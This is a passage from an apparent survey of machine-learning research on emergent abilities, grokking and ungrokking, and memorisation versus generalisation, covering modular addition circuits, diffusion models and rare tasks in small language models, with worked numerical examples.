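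One of its examples shows the risk of explaining failures too quickly. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's later model PaLM, which had a broadly similar architecture, failed the test at 62 billion parameters but passed it at 540 billion.

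Wei's team also warned that the scale at which an ability appears could fall with better data or training. In their survey, writing out the steps began to help with mathematics word problems at around 100 billion parameters and 10²³ training operations. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 now solves about three-quarters of such problems, though it used more training compute, so the earlier threshold did not depend on parameter count alone.

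In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. As *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) recounts, they plotted the same kinds of results with continuous measures such as loss, and most of the jumps became smooth curves. Wei's team had already found that on six tasks where small models scored near chance, the probability of the correct answer was improving. But they doubted that scoring explained all the jumps, because some appeared on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long answer to be exactly right. Schaeffer and his co-authors accepted that some jumps might be real.

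Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for jumps that would remain under a different measure. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. When they plotted scores against loss instead of size, the three models' scores fell on the same curve. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which were examinations and mathematics problems, every model scored no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2.

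Du's team found the same threshold with two continuous measures, the probability that the model gave to the correct choice and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the choices, so lower is better. It did fall before the threshold, but a model can lower its score without learning any answers, just by becoming less confident in its guesses. Suppose a model picks one of four choices at random and gives it a probability of 70%, with 10% for each of the others. It scores 1.02 on average. Giving each choice 25% instead lowers the score to 0.75, so a smooth curve can be as misleading about ability as a sudden jump.

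Scores rise gradually once the loss falls below the threshold. The threshold's value of 2.2 can't be compared with the losses calculated for Chinchilla, because loss depends on the tokeniser and the training text. More usefully for understanding capability collapse, models with equal losses had about equal scores, whether they were small models trained for longer or large ones trained for less time. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found similarly that abilities in much smaller networks appeared at nearly the same loss at every size, except for the smallest size in one case. If this holds more widely, we can't tell from the score alone whether a model failed for lack of data or for lack of parameters. Broad benchmarks may still miss differences on rare tasks, where Huang's team found that size mattered a great deal.

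### When training runs split in two

Most scaling studies train one model of each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) show in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that this can be very misleading. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The networks had hints about the position of each digit and wrote the answer backwards, which made the task easier than ordinary addition. For each size, they trained 200 copies that differed only in the random seed, which fixes the starting parameters and the order of the examples.

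At many sizes, the copies split into two groups, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly failed. The share of successful copies rose gradually as networks grew, but the most common score jumped from low to high at the size where successes began to outnumber failures. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure, the largest penalty on any token of the answer. The split therefore reflected a real difference in whether networks had learned to add longer numbers, even though the chance of learning this changed smoothly with size.

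Suppose that 20% of small networks learn a skill and 80% of larger ones do. An experimenter who trains one of each has a 64% chance of seeing the small network fail and the large one succeed. That result would look like a sharp threshold between the two sizes, even though some small networks learn the skill. Zhao's team did find a minimum size in the addition experiment. Single-layer networks never managed the longer sums, though they were perfect on the lengths they had trained on. Successful runs began to appear at three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence that a network of that size can't hold the solution.

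Training hundreds of large models from scratch was not feasible, so the researchers took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with about 500 million parameters, and reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values. They made 80 copies and trained each on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored close to zero. At 10%, some copies still scored near zero, while others scored 25% or above. When questions made up more than 20% of the mixture, all the copies scored at about the level of guessing or better.

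On a test with four choices, a score of zero is much worse than guessing, which would average 25%. The copies that scored zero had not learned to give a valid answer, so we can infer almost nothing from their scores about what they knew. When a small model collapses on a multiple-choice test, researchers should first check whether it can follow the answer format.

### Separate skills under a smooth curve

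Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explain how sudden changes in particular abilities could add up to a smooth loss curve. They suppose that predicting text requires a large number of separate skills, which they call quanta, and that a network either has a skill or lacks it. Networks learn the most frequently used skills first. The frequency of use follows a power law, meaning that the kth most common skill is needed for a share of predictions proportional to

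1/k^(α+1).

If a network has learned the first n skills and each missing skill adds the same penalty when it is needed, the total extra loss is proportional to 1/n^α. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the extra loss is proportional to 1/N^α, as in the parameter term of Hoffmann's formula. For data, Michaud's team assume that a network needs a minimum number of relevant examples to learn a skill. Rarer skills then require more text, so n grows as D^(1/(α+1)) and the extra loss falls as 1/D^(α/(α+1)).

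If α = 0.4, a model that has learned 1,000 skills would have learned only about 190 of them with a tenth of the data. It loses four-fifths of its skills, but only about 5% of predictions need those skills, and the extra loss nearly doubles. Testing the lost skills one by one would show hundreds of total collapses, even though the loss curve stayed smooth.

Michaud's team built an artificial task from 500 parity problems, some of which come up far more often than others. Each problem is to compute the parity of a particular set of three bits out of 100. Small networks learned each problem abruptly, at a certain amount of data or a certain network size, while the average loss fell along a power law.

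The pattern was less clear in ordinary language. Michaud's team measured the loss on about 10 million tokens for Pythia, a family of open language models of different sizes. For some tokens the loss dropped suddenly at a particular model size, but for most it improved at several sizes. The team suggests that predicting these tokens takes several skills at once. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because it could then explain both sudden and gradual curves. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) supports the idea that subtasks follow a power law, but suggests that networks learn them gradually and in parallel.

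The theory's predictions about data are also questionable. Given a parameter exponent of 0.35, it predicts a data exponent of 0.26, which is near Hoffmann's printed value of 0.28 but well below the 0.37 in the main re-fit. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the theory predicts the parameter exponent well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. The theory is most useful as proof that a smooth average can hide sharp changes, and is less reliable as a description of how language models learn.

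### What a curve can reveal about mechanism

In Michaud's theory, a skill can be an algorithm or a single stored fact, and the loss curve is the same either way. Even a lookup table that stores the answer to every question in its training data can produce this curve, if the kth most common question has a frequency proportional to 1/k^(α+1). After D training questions, the table has answers to most of those with a frequency above 1/D and few of the rarer ones. The chance that the next question is missing from the table therefore falls roughly as 1/D^(α/(α+1)), the same power law as before. Hutter derived this exponent for a simple model of learning in 2021, two years before Michaud's theory.

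A network's loss can follow a power law without the network learning useful internal features. In 2022 Maloney, Roberts and Sully analysed a model whose features are random and fixed, so training only adjusts how the model combines them. Its loss still follows a power law if the data have the right covariance, which measures how strongly each pair of quantities varies together. In principle, artificial data with no grammar, facts or arithmetic could match the covariance of real text, and a model trained on them could produce a similar curve without learning anything we would call a capability. The mathematics covers only simplified models, but it shows that smooth scaling is not evidence of either general algorithms or memorisation.

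Sudden changes are somewhat more informative, provided they still appear under a continuous measure and across many training runs. A split like the one in the addition experiment means some networks have learned something that others have not. To find out what it is, researchers need test questions on which the methods the networks might have learned give different answers.

Zhao's team did this with English grammar, training small transformers to turn statements into questions. Under the correct rule, the main auxiliary verb moves to the front, so "the dog that can bark does sleep" becomes "does the dog that can bark sleep?" A simpler rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first, which gives "can the dog that bark does sleep?" All the question examples in training fit both rules, although other training sentences favoured one or the other. On the test sentences, a network would score 100%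 if it always used the correct rule and 0% if it always used the simpler one.

When 10% of those other sentences favoured the correct rule, the average score rose steeply from near zero to about 80%. Most individual networks, however, scored either 0% or between 80% and 100%, so the same training data had led to different rules depending on the random seed. With 90% of the sentences favouring the correct rule, most six-layer networks scored 100% and a few scored 0%, while three-layer networks clustered around 70% because they applied neither rule consistently. A network that scores 0% here has learned the wrong rule and applies it every time, although its score looks like total collapse.

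## Small networks whose algorithm is known

When a task is small enough, researchers can read a network's method from its weights instead of inferring it from test scores. They can then cut the training data and see how both the method and the score change. The best-studied case is addition modulo 113, where a pure lookup table would get only about 1% of held-out pairs right.

### A jump that comes late

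Grokking is a late jump in held-out accuracy, long after a network has fitted its training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first described it in *Grokking*. They trained transformers with about 400,000 parameters to fill in missing entries in tables of operations such as division modulo 97. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn about it only from the entries containing it. One network trained on half of the division table fitted those examples in under 1,000 steps. Its held-out accuracy stayed close to chance until about step 100,000 and took almost a million steps to become nearly perfect.

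Networks trained on less data took longer to generalise. Another table had 14,400 entries, one for each way of combining two rearrangements of five objects. When the training set contained 25 to 30% of the table, removing another 1% raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would multiply the training time by five to eight. The networks still eventually got at least 99% of the held-out entries right. If an experimenter had stopped all the runs at the same step, the networks with less data would have seemed to collapse, although they only needed more training.

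The amount of data the networks needed also depended on the training method. Adding weight decay more than halved it compared with most of the other changes Power's team tried. On some operations, the networks failed to generalise at all. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they memorised the training entries but learned nothing that helped with the rest within the 100,000 steps the team allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table.

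### The algorithm in the weights

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 input pairs, using the whole training set at every step. The model fitted those pairs quickly and generalised after about 10,000 steps.

The network turns addition into rotation. Imagine a dial with 113 marks, on which the number a sits k × a marks round from the top, for some fixed whole number k called the frequency. The position of a is then the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network's first set of weights, the embedding, converts a and b into the cosines and sines of their angles. The attention layer and the layer of 512 units after it then combine the two rotations, using the identities

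cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

There is no separate step for subtracting 113, because a sum that passes 113 just goes round the dial again. Finally, the output weights score every candidate answer c from 0 to 112 with

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

This equals 1 when c is the correct answer and is smaller for every other c.

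For example, the answer to 100 + 50 is 37. With k = 14, the number 100 sits 1,400 marks round, which is 44 marks past twelve full turns, and 50 sits at mark 22, so their sum is at mark 66. The candidate 37 also sits at mark 66 and scores 1. But 45 sits at mark 65 and scores 0.998, which is too close to 1 to separate the two candidates reliably. The network separates them by adding up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The table gives the scores for three candidates with all frequencies weighted equally, although the trained network weights some more heavily than others.

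| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |

The network stores a position on each dial for each of the 113 numbers. It uses the same procedure for all 12,769 sums instead of storing their answers.

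Nanda's team tested this account by altering the network. When they deleted everything in its output except the five frequencies, its loss fell by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful noise. When they removed the parts of the hidden layer's activity that carry those frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27. Giving every answer the same probability would produce a loss of 4.73, so the network no longer had any useful method. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 each closely followed a single frequency.

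In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the analysis to other operations with a similar structure, such as combining rearrangements. Networks can also learn different solutions to the same task. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes work by Zhong and colleagues, who named the rotation method the "clock" algorithm and found that some networks learn a different algorithm, which they called "pizza", or several algorithms in parallel.

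Nanda's team also timed the stages of training. The network memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 steps. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, the rotation circuit grew and the network relied on it more for the training pairs, but held-out loss barely moved because the memorised answers still interfered. From step 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay removed what the network had memorised, and held-out loss dropped. The circuit was therefore in place well before held-out loss fell. A test of a checkpoint from step 9,000 would have shown poor held-out accuracy, which might have suggested that the network had only memorised answers.

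A network can learn an algorithm without the long delay. Nanda's team found that with enough data, training and held-out loss fall together. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) removed the delay on algorithmic tasks and produced it on images, language and molecules, so a delay is not a sign of an algorithm either. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) restricts the architecture so that it has less freedom to memorise, on the hypothesis that such a network will skip the memorising phase.

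### Why a small dataset favours memorisation

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes a theory of why networks first memorise and later generalise. The theory also predicts what should happen when experimenters remove training data. It assumes that a network can fit its training data with either a memorising circuit, which works only on the training examples, or a generalising circuit, which also works on new ones.

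Both circuits get every training example right, so accuracy on those examples gives training no reason to replace one with the other. But the loss can still fall. A network produces a raw score, or logit, for each possible answer, and a standard formula (the softmax) converts the logits into probabilities. If the correct answer's logit is 5 higher than each of the other 112, the correct answer gets a probability of 57%. If it is 10 higher, the probability is 99.5%. Gradient descent therefore keeps making the logits larger, which usually requires larger weights. Weight decay pushes the other way, because the quantity that training minimises is

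loss on the training examples + (α/2) × P²,

where α sets the strength of weight decay and P is the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared parameters.

Varma's team call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from a small parameter norm. When two circuits fit the data, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other. Grokking happens if the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn. The network memorises first because that is faster, then training gradually moves the parameter norm from the memorising circuit to the generalising one.

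A memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because it must use additional parameter norm to store each new pair. A generalising circuit's efficiency stays the same, because it already gives the right answer for new pairs and doesn't have to change. With very few examples, memorising should be more efficient. The critical dataset size is the number of examples at which the two circuits are equally efficient.

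As an invented example, suppose that for logits of a given size the rotation circuit needs a squared norm of 1,200, and a memorising circuit needs 1 for each pair it stores. Memorising then needs a smaller squared norm than the rotation circuit with 500 pairs, and a larger one with 3,000. The two are equal at 1,200 pairs, which is the critical dataset size. Stronger weight decay increases the penalty on both circuits in the same proportion, so the theory predicts that it will not move this point.

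Varma's team ran a simplified simulation in which gradient descent set the strengths of two ready-made circuits. Held-out loss fell late when the generalising circuit was more efficient than the other but was learned more slowly. It never fell when the generalising circuit was less efficient, and it fell immediately when both circuits were learned equally quickly.

The team then measured efficiency in real networks trained on addition modulo 113. Some networks could only memorise, because their training pairs had random answers that no rule could predict. The team trained others on large datasets to get networks that only generalised, and checked that the rotation algorithm accounted for more than 95% of the size of their logits. As the theory predicts, the memorising networks needed a larger parameter norm to produce the same logits when trained on more data, but the generalising networks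 did not. Efficiency also varied a lot between random seeds, perhaps because different seeds lead to different sets of frequencies.

### Taking data away from a network that has the algorithm

If the theory is right, a network that has learned the rotation algorithm should lose it when further training uses too few examples. Varma's team trained networks on all 12,769 pairs, then continued training them on subsets of seven sizes, from 390 to 1,494 pairs, with ten runs at each size. The networks kept getting every pair in the subset right. On the remaining pairs, accuracy dropped sharply once the subset was small enough, in some cases to nearly zero. With 800 to 1,000 pairs, some runs ended at around 70%. The team call this drop in accuracy ungrokking.

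The networks' initial perfect scores don't show that they used the rotation algorithm, because they had originally trained on every pair. They could have stored a complete lookup table, and further training on a subset might have made them forget the other entries. Internal measurements showed, however, that the rotation algorithm produced nearly all of their output before the further training. The smaller the subset, the less the algorithm ended up contributing to the correct logit compared with everything else, and the ratio between the two changed smoothly over six orders of magnitude. The team warn that this measure tends to overstate the strength of the rotation circuit, but that bias could hardly have produced the trend.

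The strength of weight decay barely affected where the drop occurred, as the theory predicts. Ungrokking also appeared in nine other tasks, which used other modular operations and rearrangements, and accuracy on these often fell close to zero. The experimenters had only removed training examples, so this differs from the common kind of forgetting, in which networks lose old skills when they train on new material.

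This result is a direct counterexample to the claim that a collapse shows there was no algorithm. The network had the algorithm in its weights before the experimenters cut the data and trained it further, but it ended up scoring like a lookup table. Its architecture and number of parameters stayed the same. The failure also cannot be due to the difficulty of discovering the algorithm from few examples, because the network already had it. Training replaced the algorithm because memorising so few pairs took less parameter norm. A score after the cut therefore reflects the solution that training tends to produce on the smaller dataset, which may be quite different from the solution in the original network.

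Near the critical size, neither circuit has much of an advantage, so a network might end up with a mixture. To look for such mixtures in networks trained from scratch, the team ran ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six of the 200 runs settled at a middling accuracy, which the team calls semi-grokking. Their main example reached 83%. According to the theory, this accuracy comes from an exact algorithm competing with memorised answers that are wrong on new pairs, but an experimenter who saw only the 83% might attribute it to heuristics that fail on some inputs.

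Many other runs stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of steps before generalising fully. One of them, trained on 1,532 pairs (12% of the total), reached about 55% accuracy after 8 million steps, stayed there for another 10 million and then rose to 100%. Nanda's network, trained on 30% of the pairs, took about 10,000 steps. The run with 12% still learned the algorithm, but took roughly 1,800 times as many steps.

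However, the critical dataset size can vary. A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 pairs ended near 70% accuracy. Other networks that already had the algorithm kept the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000 pairs. A network can apparently keep an algorithm with less than half the data it would need to learn it. Varma's team conclude that the concept of a critical dataset size is oversimplified, because the starting parameters and the course of training affect which circuits a network develops.

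### What this leaves open about language models

Ungrokking shows that a capability can collapse even when the network had learned an algorithm for it. It doesn't show how often large language models contain algorithms, and their training might work differently for several reasons.

Varma's theory assumes a sharp division between an efficient general solution and an inefficient lookup table, with nothing in between. A language model has to handle spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and it probably contains circuits with many different efficiencies and learning speeds. Some could be heuristics that fall between tables and algorithms in efficiency, in which case reducing the data might degrade performance in stages. Efficiency is also harder to define for a language model, because its circuits don't fit the training text perfectly. Varma's networks were trained to convergence on repeated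 passes over a few hundred or a few thousand examples, whereas a language model is often trained on most of its text only once.

The theory also relies on weight decay, but Power's network for division modulo 97 generalised without any. Varma's team suspect that gradient descent, like weight decay, tends to favour efficient circuits, which would explain why grokking without weight decay is possible but slower. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

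Even with these limits, the theory undermines an intuition behind the argument from collapse, that needing enormous amounts of data is a sign of memorisation. In Varma's account, more data makes memorisation less efficient but doesn't change the efficiency of a general algorithm. We would therefore expect a network to generalise only after training on a lot of data if an algorithm was available but memorising a smaller dataset was more efficient. This applies only to tasks that have a general solution, not to arbitrary facts.

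### How varied the training tasks must be

The experiments on modular addition change the number of examples. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) instead changed how varied the examples were and kept their number fixed. Each training sequence contained 16 examples of a linear relationship, where each output was a weighted sum of eight inputs plus some noise. A task was one set of eight weights. A transformer had to predict each new output from the earlier examples in the sequence. Every run in the main comparison used 128 million sequences, but the number of tasks they were drawn from ranged from a handful to more than a million.

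This setting lets us calculate exactly what a network should predict if it has memorised the training tasks and what it should predict if it can handle any task. The memorising predictor averages the stored tasks, favouring those that better fit the examples in the prompt. The general predictor uses ridge regression, which estimates the task's weights from the examples and pulls them slightly towards zero. Suppose each task has a single weight, the training tasks have weights of 1 and 3, and the examples in the prompt come from a task with a weight of 5. The memorising predictor would give 3, the closest stored value, while ridge regression would give a little less than 5.

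With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer's predictions matched the memorising predictor's and were poor on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved towards those of ridge regression. Raventós's team located the change more precisely by training the transformer on extra sequences without adding tasks. The extra data moved its predictions towards the memorising predictor's when there were 16,384 tasks or fewer, but towards ridge regression's when there were 32,768 or more, where it also improved performance on new tasks. More data can therefore improve or worsen generalisation, depending on how varied the data are.

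Above the threshold, the network generalised even though the memorising predictor would have had a slightly lower training loss. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, which is consistent with Varma's theory, though Raventós's team did not measure the weight norm that either solution requires.

Larger networks needed a greater variety of tasks before they generalised. For a smaller network, with four layers instead of eight, the threshold was about 2,900 tasks. With 8,000 tasks, we would therefore expect the smaller network to generalise and the larger one to memorise. Cutting the parameters would then improve performance on new tasks, the opposite of a capability collapse, because a network with less room to memorise must lower its loss in another way. This also fits the network in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, which could memorise only some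 of its sources once there were too many.

The order of learning can also be the reverse of grokking. When Raventós's team trained the smaller network on 1,024 tasks or fewer, its predictions first moved towards ridge regression and later away from it. The turning point came at a training step roughly proportional to the number of tasks raised to the power 0.47. So a network that looks as if it can only memorise may have behaved more generally earlier in training. These comparisons use the networks' predictions rather than their weights, so they show which function a network approximates but, unlike Nanda's analysis, do not show how the network computes it.

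### Image generators and growing training sets

Diffusion models, which generate most AI images, go through a similar change. During training, developers add random noise to real images and the network learns to remove it. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) points out that a network which minimised its training loss perfectly would generate near-copies of its training images. Full memorisation is therefore a failure for a diffusion model, whereas a classifier can memorise its training examples and still do well on others.

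Kadkhodaie and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, tested for memorisation without needing to understand how the network works internally. They trained two networks on sets of images with none in common. If each network had stored its own training set, the two should generate different images. With enough training images, they instead learned nearly the same function regardless of which set they were trained on, so they would turn the same starting noise into nearly the same image.

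This is strong evidence against a lookup table, because two tables with no entries in common could not agree in this way. It is weaker evidence about what the networks had learned instead. The networks shared an architecture, and Kadkhodaie's team argue that this kind of architecture favors particular ways of representing images, so both networks could have learned the same shortcuts and made the same mistakes.

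Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization to Generalization*, studied the stage between copying and generalising. They trained image models on datasets of increasing size and generated many images from each model. They called an image memorised if it had duplicates in both the training set and the generated set, and generalised if it had duplicates in neither. As the training set grew, memorised images became less common and generalised images more common. At intermediate sizes, the models also repeatedly generated images that were not in the training set. One was a shirt with a single sleeve, from a model whose training images included shirts with two sleeves and shirts with none.

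Pham's team call these images spurious, a term from older research on memory networks, where it described a defect. They were most common at the boundary between memorising and generalising. In a toy version with points on a circle, the model reproduced its training points when it had two, produced spurious points with nine, and could generate points all the way round the circle with 1,000. A test that only checked for copies of training images would have counted the one-sleeved shirt as a success, but a novel output is not necessarily a sign of general ability.

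Pham's (2026) thesis, *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, extended this work to text diffusion models with about 24 million to 384 million parameters. He corrupted some tokens in a sentence and measured how often a model restored them. Models trained on little data restored tokens in training sentences much more often than in new ones. As the training set grew, the rate fell for training sentences and rose for new ones until the two were about equal. Larger models needed more data before this change began, as in Raventós's experiments. Pham also argues that memorisation and generalisation can coexist within a single sequence, where a model recalls some tokens with high confidence while its predictions for others are uncertain.

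Whether a diffusion model memorises its training images also depends on how long it trains. Marion and Wu describe two 2025 studies, by Bonnaire and colleagues and by Favero and colleagues, which found that the step at which a model starts to memorise is proportional to the size of its training set. Suppose a model with 16,000 training images starts to memorise at step 80,000. With 2,000 images, it would start at about step 10,000. If developers stopped both runs at step 40,000, the model with more data would generate new images, while the other would have begun to copy. But the second model also generated new images before step 10,000, so it lost that ability through further training. In their own experiments with 2,048 to 16,384 small photographs, Marion and Wu confirmed that larger datasets delay memorisation, and found that larger networks begin to memorise sooner.

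Marion and Wu think this largely settles why big commercial models seldom copy, since their developers stop training long before memorisation would take over. They are much less sure what the models learn before that point. The lack of copying doesn't show that a model has learned anything, because a model that generated pure noise would never copy either.

### Rules that gradient descent does not find

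In most of the experiments so far, gradient descent could find a general solution given enough suitable data and time. In *LLM-ERM*, Singhal, Malach and colleagues (2025) studied tasks where it often could not, even though each task has a short solution. One was the parity task on strings of up to 100 bits, where the learner had to discover which ten positions were relevant.

A transformer with about 1.4 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 200 examples, got all of its training examples right but scored 50.3% on new strings of 100 bits, no better than guessing. A smaller transformer, with 75 million parameters, also did no better than chance on new strings after 1,000 passes over 100,000 examples.

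As an alternative, they searched for a program. They showed 100 examples to GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, and asked it to write a short Python function that would reproduce the answers. They tested the function on another 100 examples, allowed up to five attempts on most tasks, and kept the best function. This method scored 100% at every length they tried on the task with ten hidden positions and on several other tasks, including recognising prime numbers.

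So few examples can be enough because each one rules out about half of the remaining wrong choices. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten positions out of 100, so after roughly 44 examples only a few wrong choices are likely to remain, and after 100 there should be none. The examples contain enough information to identify the rule, and the difficulty is searching through the possibilities.

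Gradient descent is badly suited to that search because it depends on small improvements. A network that has found nine of the ten positions is still right only half the time, so a nearly correct rule scores no better than a wrong one. Singhal's team prove that for the full family of such problems, in which any set of positions may count, a simplified form of gradient descent needs exponentially more training steps as the string gets longer. Problems in which only a few positions count are much easier. There are only 161,700 ways to choose three positions out of 100, and Michaud and colleagues trained small networks that learned to solve problems of that size.

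The gap between 200 examples and 100,000 overstates the search's advantage, because GPT-5 had already learned about programming, number theory and this kind of puzzle from an enormous amount of text, largely through gradient descent. When the team put all 200 examples in the prompts of other language models and asked them to answer new cases directly, without writing a program, the models mostly did no better than chance on the hard tasks. The search recognised correctly nested brackets with only 77 to 91% accuracy, and neither method could predict a property of the output of SHA-256, a function that cryptographers designed to look random.

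The networks' results on prime numbers show how a heuristic can look like a better method. The 1.4-billion-parameter transformer classified about 90% of new numbers correctly. Much of this accuracy came from using the last digit, since a long number ending in an even digit or a 5 cannot be prime. When the team changed the data so that all the non-primes ended in 1, 3, 7 or 9, accuracy fell to around 60%.

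These results are mixed evidence for the claim that collapse reveals memorisation. They support the view that gradient descent can need far more data than it takes to identify a rule. But some of the networks did memorise, despite having 100,000 examples and a short rule to find. This was clear from their perfect score on the training examples and chance performance on new strings. Cutting the data did not reveal it, because their performance on new strings was already at chance.

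## What smaller language models lose

Huang and colleagues found that when a small language model fails at a task that a larger one can do, the small model may have had enough parameters for the task but used them for more common ones. Other researchers have compared which abilities decline first when a model has fewer parameters. Recall of facts usually declines early, while long chains of reasoning hold up in some experiments and collapse in others.

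### How common tasks crowd out rare ones

In the regression experiment by Huang's team, each input is a list of 1,024 random numbers. Each of the 32 tasks has its own features, which are fixed combinations of these numbers, and the correct answer depends on all of the task's features. The network first passes the input through a layer of N units that all the tasks share, so it can keep at most N features. It then computes the answer from the features it has kept.

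A feature's strength, or weight within its task, is the amount of error that results if the network drops it. To get the average error over the whole mixture, we multiply the strength of each dropped feature by the frequency of its task and add up the results:

average error = Σ (task frequency × feature strength), summed over the dropped features.

This is smallest if the network keeps the N features with the largest products, which is why the ranking is by utility. For example, suppose there are three tasks, each with three features of strengths 1, 0.25 and 0.11.

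| Task | Share of examples | First feature | Second feature | Third feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 0.750 | 0.188 | 0.083 |
| B | 18% | 0.180 | 0.045 | 0.020 |
| C | 7% | 0.070 | 0.018 | 0.008 |

A network with four units keeps all three features of task A and the first feature of task B, but on task C it does no better than always giving the average answer. With a fifth unit it also keeps C's first feature, which removes 73% of the error on C. Anyone who tested the two networks on task C alone would see a collapse, even though the share of error removed over the whole mixture is 88% with four units and 93% with five.

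But task C has only three features, so the four-unit network could learn it perfectly if it trained on nothing else. Its failure on C doesn't show that C is too complex for it, or that the five-unit network has stored answers to C. Longer training on the same mixture wouldn't help, because dropping C is the best use of four units. Changing the mixture so that C made up 10% of the examples and B only 15% would help, because C's first feature would then outrank A's third and the network would keep it.

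In the experiment, this ranking closely predicted the error on each task. When the researchers made the rarer tasks more complex by giving them more features of similar strength, frequency alone no longer predicted the order of learning, but frequency times strength still did.

The ranking describes the result of training but doesn't explain how a wide network learns a task that makes up as little as 0.25% of its examples. To find out, the researchers withheld the rarest task for up to 1,280 steps at a time, then supplied all the missing examples in one batch, which kept the task's overall frequency the same. Narrow networks made some progress on the task after each of these batches but lost it while training on the common tasks. Wide networks kept most of their progress and added to it with the next batch.

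The narrow networks lose their progress on rare tasks because updates for the common tasks keep changing the same units. In the researchers' analysis of a network with one unit and two tasks, what the unit has learned about the rare task shrinks to about e^(−2ηG) of its original size after G updates for the common task, where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.001, 82% remains after 100 updates but only 14% after 1,000. If the network has two units, each can specialise in one task. A network that has already fitted the common tasks makes few errors on them, so they cause only small updates. A wide network can fit the common tasks and still have units left over, whereas a narrow one always has some error left on them.

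### Rare tasks in ordinary text

For their language-model experiments, Huang's team trained OLMo models of five sizes on up to 210 billion tokens of text, with one of two invented tasks mixed in. They picked 100 arbitrary tokens and assigned each a number from 0 to 99. The models never saw these assignments. In the comparison task, two of these tokens are followed by a third token that indicates whether the first number is smaller than the second. In "address analyze pony", for example, "pony" means true. In the addition task, the third token's number is the sum of the first two, modulo 100. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs, and the models trained on half of them.

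The researchers varied how often the comparison examples appeared, from about 1,000 in every batch to one in every ten batches. With 10 to 100 examples per batch, models of different sizes that had the same loss on ordinary text also had about the same loss on the task. This matches what Du and colleagues found with broad benchmarks. With only one example per batch, the pattern no longer held. The smaller models stopped improving on the task one after another, while the larger ones continued to improve.

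With one example per batch, a model saw about 50,000 examples during training, and each training pair appeared ten times. The larger models saw no more examples than the smaller ones, so a lack of information about the rule can't explain why the smaller models did worse. The larger models also did better at equal training compute, even though the smaller models had then processed more text.

The researchers found signs of the same interference as in the regression experiment. They measured how closely the updates from ordinary text lined up with the update the comparison task needed, on a scale where 0 means the two are unrelated. In the 1-billion-parameter model the average was almost exactly 0, with a spread of 0.02. In the 20-million-parameter model it was 0.10, with a spread of 0.09, so ordinary text often changed the units the task relied on. Spacing the examples further apart also raised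 the loss on the task, even when the number of examples stayed the same.

The larger models also reached high accuracy on held-out pairs. Storing more of the rare examples would lower the loss on training pairs, but it would not explain this accuracy. A pure lookup table would get half of the held-out comparisons and 1% of the additions right by guessing, or about 75% and 50% if it could also use stored pairs in reverse. On the addition task, only larger models with frequent examples showed grokking.

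The models' internal activity is also hard to reconcile with a table. In a model that had learned the comparison task, the 100 tokens lay in numerical order along a single direction. When the researchers moved one token to another's position along that direction, the model gave the correct answer for the second token 96% of the time. A table of separate pairs would not have this ordering. For addition, they found wave-like patterns similar to those in the rotation algorithm that Nanda and colleagues described. These patterns were stronger in larger models and with more frequent examples, and they accompanied high held-out accuracy.

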